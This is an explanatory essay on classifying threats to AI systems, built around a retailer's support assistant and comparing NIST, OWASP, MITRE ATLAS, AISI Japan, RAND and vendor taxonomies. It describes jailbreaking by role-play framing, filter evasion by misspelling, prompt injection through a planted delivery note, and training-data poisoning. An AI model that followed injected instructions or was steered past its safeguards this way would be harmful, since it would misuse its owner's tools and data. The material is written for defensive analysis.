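# Classifying Threats to AI Systems: Parameter Theft, Unauthorised Access, Loss of Service and Undesired Behaviour

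## What can go wrong with an AI system, and by which routes

AI security is the part of information security that deals with systems containing a machine-learned model, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a fraud detector. These systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software because they run on servers, rely on passwords and include other people's code. They also have weaknesses that come from the model, because nobody wrote its behaviour down as rules. One simple way to sort the threats is by what goes wrong for the owner or the users. The model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, may leak. Someone may gain access they should not have, the service may stop or slow down, or the system may behave in ways its owner does not want. No standards body appears to have published exactly this list. OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security, has a similar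 definition of AI security. It covers unauthorised access, disclosure and disruption, and counts unwanted manipulation of a model's behaviour as a form of modification.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a retailer puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece (a token) at a time. The retailer rents access to the model from the developer that trained it, through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that different organisations often train a generative model, deploy it and build applications on it.

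A customer logs in, writes that the kettle in her last order came with a cracked lid, and asks for her £30 back. The website checks who she is and what she may see. Her message then reaches the application layer, the retailer's own program between the website and the model. An input filter there checks the message against a list of content the retailer wants to block, such as abuse or gambling spam, and finds no match. The application then assembles the text for the model, starting with the system prompt, a set of instructions the customer never sees. The model is instructed to be polite, discuss only orders, refund up to £50 within thirty days of delivery, and send larger requests to a member of staff. The customer's message comes after these instructions.

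The combined text goes to the developer's back end, meaning the servers, inference software and storage that run the model. The back end also holds the model's parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

The model first outputs a request, in an agreed format, to look up the customer's orders. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The result shows that the kettle arrived nine days ago, and the model next outputs a request to the refund tool for £30. A tool is any program that the application will run when the model's output contains a request for it. The refund goes through, the application calls the model once more, and the customer gets an apology and a confirmation. The enterprise environment consists of the order database, the payment account and the retailer's other data, accounts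 and programs within the assistant's reach.

On each of those three calls, the model received the retailer's instructions, the customer's words and, after the lookup, the database record as one continuous text, and many of the problems start with this mixing of sources.

The system diagram in No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on threat modelling, puts the user in a low-trust zone, the API layer in a medium-trust zone, and the databases and the model's servers in a high-trust zone. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, takes nearly the opposite view of the model, recommending that designers treat it as a potential attacker and give it nothing they would not give an attacker. The two views can be reconciled, because the retailer may have good grounds to trust that the servers are running the right model but none to trust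 a refund request that the model produced from a stranger's message.

In October 2025, engineers at Meta proposed a rule of thumb for such designs. Willison (2025) discusses it in *Prompt injection* with approval and some reservations. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The retailer's assistant has all three, so under Meta's rule it should not act without supervision. A person could approve each refund, for instance, but the retailer was hoping to save that labour.

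### The four outcomes

Parameter leakage is the loss of some or all of a model's parameters, whether someone copies the files or works out the values from the model's outputs. RAND, a US research organisation, uses "weights" for all the learnable parameters that training produces, and notes that whoever takes them can exploit what the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. In the example, the loss falls on the developer; the retailer never held the parameters and might not even hear of the leak. If the retailer had downloaded a model with openly published weights, the only secret to lose would be whatever it had added by further training on its own data. Querying a model many times and training another on the answers is a borderline case, because it copies the model's behaviour, usually in a weaker form, without recovering the parameters.

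Unauthorised access means that someone reaches data or functions to which they have no right, and it can be divided by where the intruder ends up. An intruder in the back end is on the developer's machines, and might read the conversations of many companies' customers or use the computing power for free. An intruder in the enterprise environment can reach the retailer's orders and payments. The attacker may get in through the assistant itself. nccdavid gives the example of a model that compares financial records and so can read several users' data at once. An attacker whom the ordinary interface would block may be able to get the model to fetch the records instead. If the retailer's assistant can open every order in the database, the only safeguard against one shopper seeing another's home address is that the model does not output it.

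The split matters because the developer and the retailer have to deal with different threats. The developer patches the inference software and guards the storage, and the retailer can do little there beyond choosing its supplier well. The retailer alone decides which records the assistant may open. TAG (2026) divides responsibility in much the same way, assigning the model to the developer and the application and its local data to the enterprise security team. It is an industry handbook on a vendor's website, so it is evidence of how the industry describes these responsibilities, not of who is liable.

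The defences differ too. Back ends need ordinary server security. For the enterprise side, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a UK National Cyber Security Centre post by David C, passes on a principle from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The order lookup would then run with the logged-in customer's rights, so it could not return other people's orders whatever the model produced. A company that hosts its own model needs both kinds of defence.

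Service disruption means that the assistant goes down or its service degrades, for example when it takes a minute to answer. It also includes runaway cost. If the developer bills by the amount of text it processes, a flood of long requests can run up a bill the retailer cannot justify, even while the assistant works perfectly.

Undesired behaviour is output or action that the owner has ruled out or did not intend. For example, the logistics firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on request, according to an Economist article quoted by Willison (2025) in *Why AI systems might never be secure*. In this case, undesired behaviour also led to loss of service.

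This outcome does not need an attacker. A customer may ask in good faith whether sale items can go back, and the assistant, with nothing in its instructions on the subject, may produce a sixty-day returns policy that does not exist. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge failures of this kind, inaccuracy among them, and set them aside because the research literature on attacks does not cover them. So a count of attacks will understate how often systems misbehave. (The other outcomes can happen by accident too: a busy sale day can slow the assistant, and a careless permission can expose the orders.)

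### The four attack vectors

An attack vector is the route or technique an attacker uses to cause an outcome. An attacker can carry out the four below using only the chat window.

Jailbreaking is getting a model to do what its training or safeguards should make it refuse. For example, the assistant may normally decline to mock competitors but write a rude limerick about a rival shop when a customer presents the request as part of a play. Jailbreaks can work because refusal is a learned tendency. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then train it further to curb unwanted outputs, and a jailbreak recovers some of what the later training suppressed.

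Input obfuscation disguises an input so that a filter fails to catch it but the model can still interpret it. If the retailer's filter blocks messages containing the word "casino", a misspelt "casino" may pass, and the model will still interpret it correctly. Plain rewording can also get past such a filter, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases.

In a business-logic bypass, someone gets the application to break the rules of the process it serves. For example, a customer with a four-month-old toaster says it arrived last week, and the assistant believes the claim and approves the return. Filters and safety training would not stop this message, because an honest customer with a new toaster would write the same thing. The weakness is that the application leaves a business rule to the model's judgement when a program could have checked it.

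Context overloading fills the model's input with so much material that the model follows its instructions less reliably or runs short of resources. This can happen without malice. For example, a customer might paste in a three-hundred-page appliance manual and ask at the end about a kettle. The reply comes slowly, costs the retailer many times the usual amount, and may leave out the request for an order number that the system prompt requires. One message can also combine several of these vectors, and the same vector can serve different purposes.

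### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that the model takes in, so that it follows them instead of the operator's or the user's. A jailbreak is an attempt by the person in the conversation to get the model to do something it ought to refuse. For example, the courier's delivery note, stored with the order, might contain a sentence telling the assistant to praise the courier in every reply. When the customer asks about her kettle, the lookup brings in the note and the assistant praises the courier. This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the customer wasn't trying to manipulate the model and the model had no training against praising couriers.

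The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is a language for database commands, and a badly written site pastes a visitor's text into a command, where part of it may run as a command itself. Programmers prevent this by passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes it. David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone can trick into using privileges they lack themselves.

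Newer evidence points the other way. Willison quotes a test that Anthropic commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs, on versions of coding agents available in July 2026. None of 720 attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, succeeded against three of its recent models. Willison would love to believe the result but is not yet convinced. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent; if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit is nearer 4 per cent. The result also may not apply to shop assistants, since the test was on coding agents. Still, it makes "unsolvable" seem a less safe prediction than it did in 2025.

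Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, notes that both OWASP's list of top risks and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues treat a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. They use "direct prompt injection" for cases where that user's instructions compete with the system prompt. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, developers who equate the two tend to dismiss both, reasoning that a model saying something embarrassing is its vendor's problem. But when a planted delivery note reaches the refund tool, the harm falls on the retailer.

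### Attackers, vulnerabilities and what security protects

A vulnerability is the weakness that a vector exploits. In the toaster example, the attacker is a customer who wants money he is not owed, and his vector is a business-logic bypass. The vulnerability is that the thirty-day rule appears only in the system prompt, while the refund tool pays without checking any date. The outcome is a refund against policy, which is a form of undesired behaviour. The retailer can do little about dishonest customers and cannot list every way they might tell the lie, but a few lines of code in the refund tool would remove the vulnerability.

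Attackers often don't need to break in. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) noted in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for Microsoft's engineers, that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's API. What a person controls matters more than whether they broke in. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over queries, over outside material that the model takes in while running, over training data and over the model itself. Any shopper controls queries, and the courier who writes delivery notes controls some of the outside material, though they probably haven't thought about it.

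Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information secret, here the parameters and the order records. Integrity means keeping information correct, so that the refund ledger records what the retailer owes. Availability means that the service works when people need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) connects eleven types of attack to these properties. Three of the four outcomes fit the properties fairly well. Leakage is a loss of confidentiality, disruption is a loss of availability, and unauthorised access is a loss of confidentiality and sometimes of integrity. Undesired behaviour fits less well. A false refund is a failure of integrity, but when a bot swears at someone who asked it to, no secret has leaked and no record is wrong.

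### What different kinds of evidence can show

Conceptual work can show whether a set of categories is complete and whether a route from vector to outcome is coherent, but not how often anyone uses that route. Laboratory experiments show that an attack is possible under stated conditions, and sometimes how much it costs. They usually measure the attack success rate, which needs careful reading because it can be a share of attempts or of targets. If an attacker tries ten times against each of a hundred targets and succeeds once against each, the rate is 10 per cent of attempts but 100 per cent of targets.

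Benchmarks use fixed sets of attacks, which allows fair comparison between models but can make a defence look much stronger than it is. According to Willison's account, *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with fourteen authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated all twelve. Such contests show what motivated people can do with repeated attempts, but they don't measure how many people would make that effort outside a contest.

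The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* separates real-world attacks from proofs of concept, a distinction that applies to field evidence generally. A vulnerability record shows that a product had a weakness, not that anyone exploited it. Honeypots, decoy systems that researchers deliberately leave exposed, show what attackers try, but not against a defended company. Incident reports show that something happened to a real system, but companies disclose selectively and nobody knows the total number of incidents. Experts can estimate things that no one has measured, such as how likely a state is to steal a leading model's parameters, but their estimates are only as good as their record on questions that could later be checked.

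## Conceptual work: how published classifications sort the threats

Published classifications group threats to AI systems in at least five ways: by outcome, by attack surface (the part of the system attacked), by stage of the model's life, by the attacker's tactic and by the underlying vulnerability. Suppose a thief steals an administrator's password, logs in to the developer's servers and copies the model behind the retailer's support assistant. The outcome is parameter leakage, the surface is the stored model and the stage is after deployment. The tactics are obtaining credentials and then taking data out, and the vulnerability may be a login page that asks only for a password. All five descriptions are correct, but each groups the theft with different threats and suggests a different remedy.

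An early scheme appeared in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They had spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind, and they placed each attack on three axes. An attack is causative if it changes what the system learns, and exploratory if it only probes a system that has finished learning. It is targeted if the attacker cares about a particular input, and indiscriminate if any error will do. It harms integrity if something bad gets past the filter, and availability if the filter makes so many mistakes that people give up on it. For example, a spammer who fills junk mail with ordinary business words, so that the filter learns to block real business mail, carries out a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. Because the axes are independent, an attack can be described on all three without choosing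 one as its main category, an advantage that many later lists lack.

### Attack surface and stage of life

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, classifies attacks first by the surface they target. Its *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), the second edition of a guide from March 2025, covers twelve types of attack on four surfaces. The training surface consists of the data and programs that shape the model. The model surface is the trained model, including its files, its weights and the memory it occupies while running. The input surface includes documents and sensor readings as well as users' messages, and the output surface is whatever the model returns. The institute links each attack type to impacts from a list of fifteen, grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability.

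| Main surface | Attack type | What the attacker does | Linked impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Adds crafted examples to the training data | C: training data leakage; I: model malfunction; A: failure of unlearning |
| Training | Model poisoning | Alters the training program or the model | C: training data leakage; I: model malfunction, interpretability malfunction; A: computational waste |
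| Model | Code injection | Hides a program in a model file, to run when someone loads it | I: system compromise |
| Model | Post-training manipulation | Retrains or trims a finished model | C: training data leakage; I: safeguard bypass |
| Model | Side-channel | Observes or disturbs the hardware that runs the model | C: leakage of the model, training data, inputs and outputs; I: model malfunction |
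| Input | Evasion | Crafts an input that the model misjudges | I: model malfunction, interpretability malfunction; A: task abandonment |
| Input | Energy-latency | Crafts an input that takes unusual time or power to process | A: computational waste |
| Input | Prompt injection | Supplies adversarial instructions, directly or through a source the model reads | C: leakage of training data, application information, inputs and reference information; I: model malfunction, safeguard bypass, system compromise; I and A: internal data corruption; A: unintended refusal |
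| Input | Knowledge poisoning | Plants false material in a store the model consults | I: model malfunction |
| Output | Model extraction | Infers the model from many answers | C: model leakage |
| Output | Training and reference information gathering | Infers from answers what data the system holds | C: leakage of training data and reference information |
| Output | Prompt stealing | Works back from an output to the prompt | C: leakage of application information and inputs |

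Reference information is material the application looks up to answer a question, such as the retailer's order records. Application information includes the system prompt. Unlearning means removing particular examples from what a model has learned, for instance after a customer asks a company to delete her data. An interpretability malfunction corrupts the system's explanation of a decision.

Prompt injection can lead to nine of the fifteen impacts, across all three properties, while model extraction leads to one. So the surface tells the retailer where to put a check but, for prompt injection, very little about what the check protects. (The institute uses the term broadly, and cites jailbreaking papers under it.)

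More helpfully, AISI Japan also records what an attacker needs for each link. The links from prompt injection to system compromise and to unintended refusal, for example, require control over material that the model looks up. The courier who writes delivery notes has that control, but an ordinary shopper does not. The listed side-channel attacks need things like access to physical memory, a shared processor cache or the device itself, which neither the courier nor the shopper has.

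The links are based on published research. For the second edition, the institute reviewed four large security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 papers. An entry therefore means that researchers reported the attack under particular conditions, often very different from those of a commercial chatbot. For instance, the papers cited for model extraction describe attacks on image classifiers, models of tabular data and an older kind of text network, but none on a large language model. The institute cautions that the targets shown in its summary are not necessarily the only ones.

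The guide leaves out theft of a model by someone who breaks in through a flaw in a network device. Such a thief doesn't interfere with training or inference, or manipulate the model's input or output, and the institute assumes that ordinary security measures deal with the break-in. This boundary is sensible for a guide to attacks peculiar to AI, but a developer who used the guide as a checklist would miss the most direct way to lose a whole model. RAND has published a separate study of that danger.

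OWASP's AI Exchange, an open guide whose author group has over 170 members, does include ordinary break-ins. Its *AI Security Overview* divides threats into those that arise during development, those that come through use of the model, and other threats to the running system. Because these categories combine the stage of the system's life with the attack surface, model theft appears in three places. *Input threats* covers copying a model by collecting its answers, under the name "model exfiltration". *Runtime conventional security threats* covers breaking into the live system and taking the parameters from memory or storage, a "direct runtime model leak". Theft from the engineers' environment falls under development-time threats.

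A reader who wants to know how a model can leak has to look in three chapters of the Exchange, but each chapter has its own defences and often its own team. Limiting queries, for example, slows someone who copies a model through its answers but doesn't protect the copy on a stolen laptop. The Exchange also has a matrix that groups threats first by asset and harm, so all three kinds of theft sit in neighbouring rows under "model confidentiality". In effect, it classifies the same threats twice, once for people who build defences and once for people who start from what they might lose.

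### The attacker's steps and the weaknesses behind them

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government, modelled its ATLAS catalogue on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. In both, a tactic is the reason an attacker takes a particular step. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics. They begin with reconnaissance and gathering resources, and continue through initial access, stealing credentials, gaining higher permissions and moving between systems. Those towards the end include exfiltration, meaning the theft of data or AI artefacts, and impact, where the attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys the system. Fourteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model, which can be as simple as using a product that contains one, and staging an attack, for example by training a substitute model to practise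 on.

The catalogue lists 101 techniques under these tactics, according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party copy of the May 2026 release. They include exfiltration through a model's API and exfiltration "via cyber means", so stealing a model by querying it and stealing it by copying its files are different techniques under the same tactic. Classifying threats by life-cycle stage separates the two.

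MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Acquiring public AI artefacts is rated as realised, and acquiring public datasets as demonstrated. Reading a target's technical blog is rated only as feasible, presumably because of what MITRE could document rather than any doubt that attackers do it. Few other schemes indicate the evidence for their entries. The sequence of steps also suits rehearsing attacks. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project team has begun writing code that replays them, with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot among the first scenarios.

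Every tactic, however, involves an adversary with a goal, so no tactic covers the assistant that invents a sixty-day returns policy for an honest customer.

Another approach sorts threats by the weakness in the system, regardless of who exploits it. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report published in July, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examine each component of a generative system, from the training data and the splitting of text into tokens, through the layers of the network, to the interfaces of the deployed product. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability and argue that most differ in kind from ordinary software flaws, because they come from the data, the statistics of learning and the trade-offs in what developers train a model to do. Unlike a faulty line of code, many of these vulnerabilities have only a partial fix,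 so the owner must contain the damage through design, monitoring and limits on use.

RAND's researchers judge that training data carry the greatest overall risk of any component, since a weakness planted there can persist through later deployments. This judgement is about where harm could start, not how many attacks have occurred. They also find major exposure in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, and in the systems that fetch documents for it. Sorting threats by component is probably the most useful approach for an engineer, because it shows which part needs work. But RAND's breakdown stops at the deployment interface. In the toaster refund, the missing date check was beyond that interface, in the retailer's own refund tool, so no study of the model's components would have found it.

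### Goals and outcomes

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. Three of the objectives mirror the traditional security properties: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The addition suggests that Vassilev and colleagues also found the three properties too narrow for a chatbot that gives forbidden help. They treat extraction of a model as a privacy attack, alongside the recovery of personal data used in training. But a developer whose parameters leak suffers a very different loss from a patient whose records leak, and the four-outcome list separates the two.

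In *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, David Lu (2026) of HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, explains why his team had to rebuild its taxonomy of adversarial prompts. The earlier version had nine objectives in a single flat list, and Lu acknowledges that they were not all the same kind of thing. Evading a filter, for example, is a step towards an attacker's goal. Getting round a model's safety training may likewise be only the step before stealing data or triggering a payment.

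The June 2026 version separates techniques from objectives and groups the objectives under the three security properties. Confidentiality has nine objectives, including system prompt exposure, leakage between customers and model extraction. Integrity also has nine, including workflow manipulation, unauthorised tool use, misinformation and content policy violations. Availability has four: denial of service, slower replies, inflated cost ("denial of wallet"), and exhaustion of the context window or of an agent's processing loop. The three group labels closely resemble NIST's.

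Lu's further reason for keeping objectives out of the description of techniques is that an analyst can observe the prompt and the system's response but has to infer what the attacker wanted. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal its refund limit may be planning a fraud or may just be curious. This is equally a reason to prefer outcomes to objectives, because the retailer can establish that the limit leaked without knowing why anyone wanted it.

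The common names for attack vectors do not meet Lu's test very well. "Business-logic bypass" describes a result as much as a route, and Lu lists workflow manipulation as an objective. "Context overloading" describes a method, but exhausting the context window is also an objective. Jailbreaking was an objective in the old list and is now more often a means to one. The names remain useful because practitioners know them, but they do not form a consistent set of categories.

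### Lists that mix principles

OWASP's two top-ten lists are meant to raise awareness, and their entries mix causes with results. The 2025 list for language-model applications includes causes such as prompt injection, supply-chain weaknesses and poisoning, and results such as misinformation and the disclosure of sensitive information. An earlier version had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 list puts copying a model through heavy querying under "unbounded consumption", together with runaway cost, on the reasonable ground that limiting use helps against both. OWASP AI Exchange warns that the list is deliberately incomplete.

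OWASP's companion list for agents, released in December 2025, covers systems that act through tools. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. It omits parameter theft, probably because the organisation deploying an agent often does not hold the model.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) try to fit all the threats into one hierarchy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and add 25 categories of harmful content. They argue that security and content threats should be classified together, since an attacker may use one injected instruction both to get past a content filter and to take private data. Their numbering places each technique under one objective, although they acknowledge that techniques often serve several.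 The numbering therefore lacks the independence of Barreno's axes.

Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with existing ones on seven dimensions, including content safety, lifecycle and supply chain. Cisco's framework gets a full "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme gets more than one. Cisco is rating its own framework here, and some of the marks look harsh. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added a tactic in October 2025 whose description specifically names AI agents as valuable targets. The criticism of ATLAS's content coverage is fairer, because a catalogue of intrusion steps has no natural place for offensive text.

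These schemes classify goal hijacking in very different ways. OWASP's agent list includes it as a separate risk. Chang and colleagues classify it as an objective and list direct prompt injection as one of four techniques for achieving it. OWASP AI Exchange advises treating it as an impact and prompt injection as the route to it. A company that added up "goal hijacking" and "prompt injection" across reports based on different schemes could easily count the same event twice.

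### The schemes under the four outcomes

The table below places the schemes' main categories under the four outcomes. The last column holds categories that name a cause or a step, or that fit none of the outcomes well. The placements are judgements, and some categories could go in two columns.

| Scheme | Parameter leakage | Unauthorised access | Service disruption | Undesired behaviour | No clear place |
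|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Privacy compromise, where the target is the model | Privacy compromise, where the target is other data | Availability breakdown | Integrity violation; misuse enablement | Privacy compromise, where the target is training data |
| AISI Japan | Model leakage | System compromise; internal data corruption; leakage of inputs, outputs, application and reference information | Computational waste; task abandonment | Model malfunction; interpretability malfunction; safeguard bypass; unintended refusal | Training data leakage; failure of unlearning |
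| OWASP AI Exchange | Model confidentiality | Confidentiality of input and of added data; harm to ordinary IT assets | Availability of the model | Integrity of model behaviour | Training data confidentiality |
| OWASP list for language models (2025) | Unbounded consumption, in part | Sensitive information disclosure; system prompt leakage; vector and embedding weaknesses | Unbounded consumption | Misinformation; excessive agency | Prompt injection; supply chain; poisoning; improper output handling |
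| OWASP list for agents (2025) | None | Identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution | Cascading failures, in part | Goal hijacking; tool misuse; exploitation of human trust; rogue agents | Supply chain; memory and context poisoning; insecure communication between agents |
| MITRE | Exfiltration, where the target is the model | Model access; initial access; credential access; privilege escalation; lateral movement | Impact, in part | Impact, in part | Nine tactics that are steps on the way, such as reconnaissance |
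| Chang and colleagues (two of 19 objectives) | – | Communication compromise | – | Goal hijacking | – |
| Lu | Model extraction | Exposure of user data, secrets and system prompts; leakage between customers | Denial of service; latency; cost; exhaustion | Task redirection; workflow manipulation; misinformation; content policy violation | Training-data extraction |

The table has no row for RAND's 31 classes because they are types of weakness, and one weakness can lead to several outcomes. For instance, poor control over what enters the context window might let someone read another customer's order or run up the retailer's bill.

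### Overlaps and gaps

Training data appear in the last column four times. Suppose the retailer had trained its own model further on old support conversations, and a stranger got it to output a former customer's address. This meets the definition of unauthorised access, because the stranger has reached data he had no right to. But no parameters have leaked, and he has entered neither the back end nor the enterprise environment. It seems best to count what a model has memorised as a third place that someone can reach, alongside those two.

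Some cases still fit badly. OWASP AI Exchange describes an attack in which someone enters a particular person's details into a model and studies the response to find out whether that person was in the training data. The attacker already has the details and learns only whether the person was included. If the model was trained on the patients of one clinic, though, inclusion would reveal that the person was a patient there, which could itself be confidential.

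Leaked conversations are easier to classify as unauthorised access, although the victim may not be the system's owner. A provider must receive a customer's message in readable form to process it, and it may keep logs. An intruder who reads those logs has gained access to the back end, but the people harmed are shoppers who may never have heard of the provider. AISI Japan also lists research in which an attacker with access to a processor's cache recovers the text a language model is handling, which is unauthorised access even though the attacker opens no files.

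Poisoning of training data does not belong to any single outcome. If someone plants conversations in the retailer's training data so that the assistant recommends one brand of kettle whenever a customer mentions limescale, the retailer could not notice anything wrong until a customer mentions it. The outcome is then undesired behaviour, but poisoning can also cause training data to leak or defeat an attempt at unlearning, so it cannot always be classified as undesired behaviour. A register of outcomes would also miss a poisoned model that had not yet misbehaved. This is the most serious gap if Alhajjar and colleagues are right that training data carry the greatest risk.

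Unauthorised access poses a different classification problem because it is usually a means to another harm. The thief with the administrator's password gained access and then leaked the parameters. Counting both gives two outcomes for one crime, but counting only the leak hides a weakness that the next intruder may use. MITRE treats several forms of access purely as steps. But access can also be the whole harm, as when a shopper reads a neighbour's order history and does nothing more with it. A workable rule is to record every outcome of an event and mark the one that caused the loss. There will then be more outcomes than events, which anyone comparing figures needs to know.

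Service disruption and undesired behaviour overlap when a model refuses to work. For example, a planted note could make an assistant decline every question about refunds, leaving customers without service while the servers run normally. AISI Japan counts unintended refusal as a loss of availability. OWASP AI Exchange would decide by purpose, treating unwanted behaviour as a harm to integrity if it serves to deceive users and a harm to availability if it serves to disrupt operations. But Lu says an analyst cannot observe purpose, so the effect is a safer guide. Judged by effect, refusal is a loss of service when the assistant refuses nearly everyone and undesired behaviour when it wrongly refuses a few customers.

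Undesired behaviour is the most varied of the four threats. It includes the rude limerick, the false refund, the invented returns policy and the kettle recommendation, which have little in common except that the owner objects to them. Seven of the eighteen rows in the OWASP AI Exchange's matrix concern the integrity of model behaviour, and only one concerns its availability. Lu divides content violations alone into nine subtypes, Cisco has its 25 categories, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a classification just for jailbreaks. It helps at least to separate what a system outputs from what it does, because a bad answer may embarrass the retailer, but a bad refund immediately costs it money.

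Whether behaviour counts as undesired also depends on what the owner wants. If a seller of fake medicines sets up a chatbot to deceive sick people and it does so reliably, its behaviour is not undesired in this sense. The deception does real harm, but that harm comes from the owner's use of the system and falls outside a list of what can go wrong for owners and users.

### Why keep a short list of outcomes

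A security team might reasonably prefer to classify threats by confidentiality, integrity and availability, which its members already know and which Lu adopted partly for that reason. However, the four outcomes separate the loss of a model from the loss of other data, and these losses usually affect different companies and call for different responses. The four outcomes also give a plain name to misbehaviour, which fits the three properties badly.

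The stronger reason for a short list is that people can apply it early, when they know little. The morning after an incident, the retailer may know that refunds went out against policy or that the bill tripled overnight. It will not yet know the technique, and it may never learn the motive or even whether there was an attacker. A first incident report can often include only the outcome. Researchers can separately measure whether two people would choose the same label for the same case.

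A short list should also last longer. AISI Japan's list grew from eleven impacts to fifteen in thirteen months, and Lu removed or demoted seven techniques in a single update. Such revisions are healthy in a detailed taxonomy, but they make it hard to compare one year with the next. In both cases, the changes could fit under the three broad headings without adding a fourth. The four outcomes should be about as stable, but only because they are so coarse.

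Outcomes are too coarse to show what needs repair. The retailer therefore also needs to record the vector and the vulnerability in separate columns, much as Barreno and colleagues placed each attack on independent axes. Its entry for the toaster would list undesired behaviour as the outcome, business-logic bypass as the vector, and the refund tool's failure to check the delivery date as the vulnerability.

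## Reasoning from attack vector to outcome, with a worked example

Once the retailer records vectors and outcomes in separate columns, it can work out which vectors lead to which outcomes. The table below shows this for an assistant like the retailer's, which runs on a rented model and has an order lookup and a refund tool. The attacker can only supply text. "Direct" means the outcome follows as soon as the vector succeeds, and "step" means something else must also go wrong.

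| Vector | Parameter leakage | Unauthorised access | Service disruption | Undesired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | No plausible path: the model never receives its own parameters as text, so it has nothing to repeat. | Step: the model may request a stranger's record, but the lookup must release it. | Step: the owner may switch off an assistant that misbehaves, as DPD did. | Direct: the output that the model should have refused is itself the outcome. |
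| Input obfuscation | No plausible path: a disguised request for parameters fails for the same reason as a plain one. | Step: the disguise hides a request for records from the filter, but the model and the lookup must still act on it. | Step: the disguise may hide a request for an enormously long reply. | Step: the message gets past the filter, but the model must still do as it asks. |
| Business-logic bypass | No plausible path: none of the retailer's processes hands out parameters. | Direct: if the assistant decides who counts as the account holder, a false claim is enough. | Step: a customer who talks his way past a usage allowance can then run up the bill. | Direct: a refund against policy is the outcome. |
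| Context overloading | No plausible path: a slow or confused model still has no parameters to output. | Step: a rule against disclosure may lose its force, but the lookup must release the record. | Direct: long inputs take up time, memory and money. | Direct: the model may neglect the retailer's instructions, even if the customer meant no harm. |

Each vector can contribute to three outcomes, and four vectors can lead to each outcome except parameter leakage. A retailer whose bill has tripled therefore cannot conclude that someone overloaded the context, and blocking long messages will not rule out another tripled bill.

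As an exception to one cell, a jailbreak gives access directly when the information is already in the model or its input, such as a memorised address or the system prompt, because no tool has to release it.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a medical system, shows the same pattern. Prompt injection can contribute to misdiagnosis, unauthorised procedures and wrong medication, and each of these harms has several other causes, such as tampering with the model. The study also labels each link between a cause and a harm as direct or indirect. For example, an error in the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the system's steps, is a direct cause of an unauthorised procedure but only an indirect cause of a misdiagnosis.

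### How the vectors differ

Input obfuscation is the only vector in the table that never causes an outcome directly, because it only disguises another attack. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks by how the text was built. Obfuscation appeared in 252 templates and was the only element in four. That last figure is low partly because almost any command counts as a second element under the labelling rules, but those rules also rest on the idea that obfuscation must have something to disguise. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into seven stages and likewise spreads evasion across them instead of making it a separate stage.

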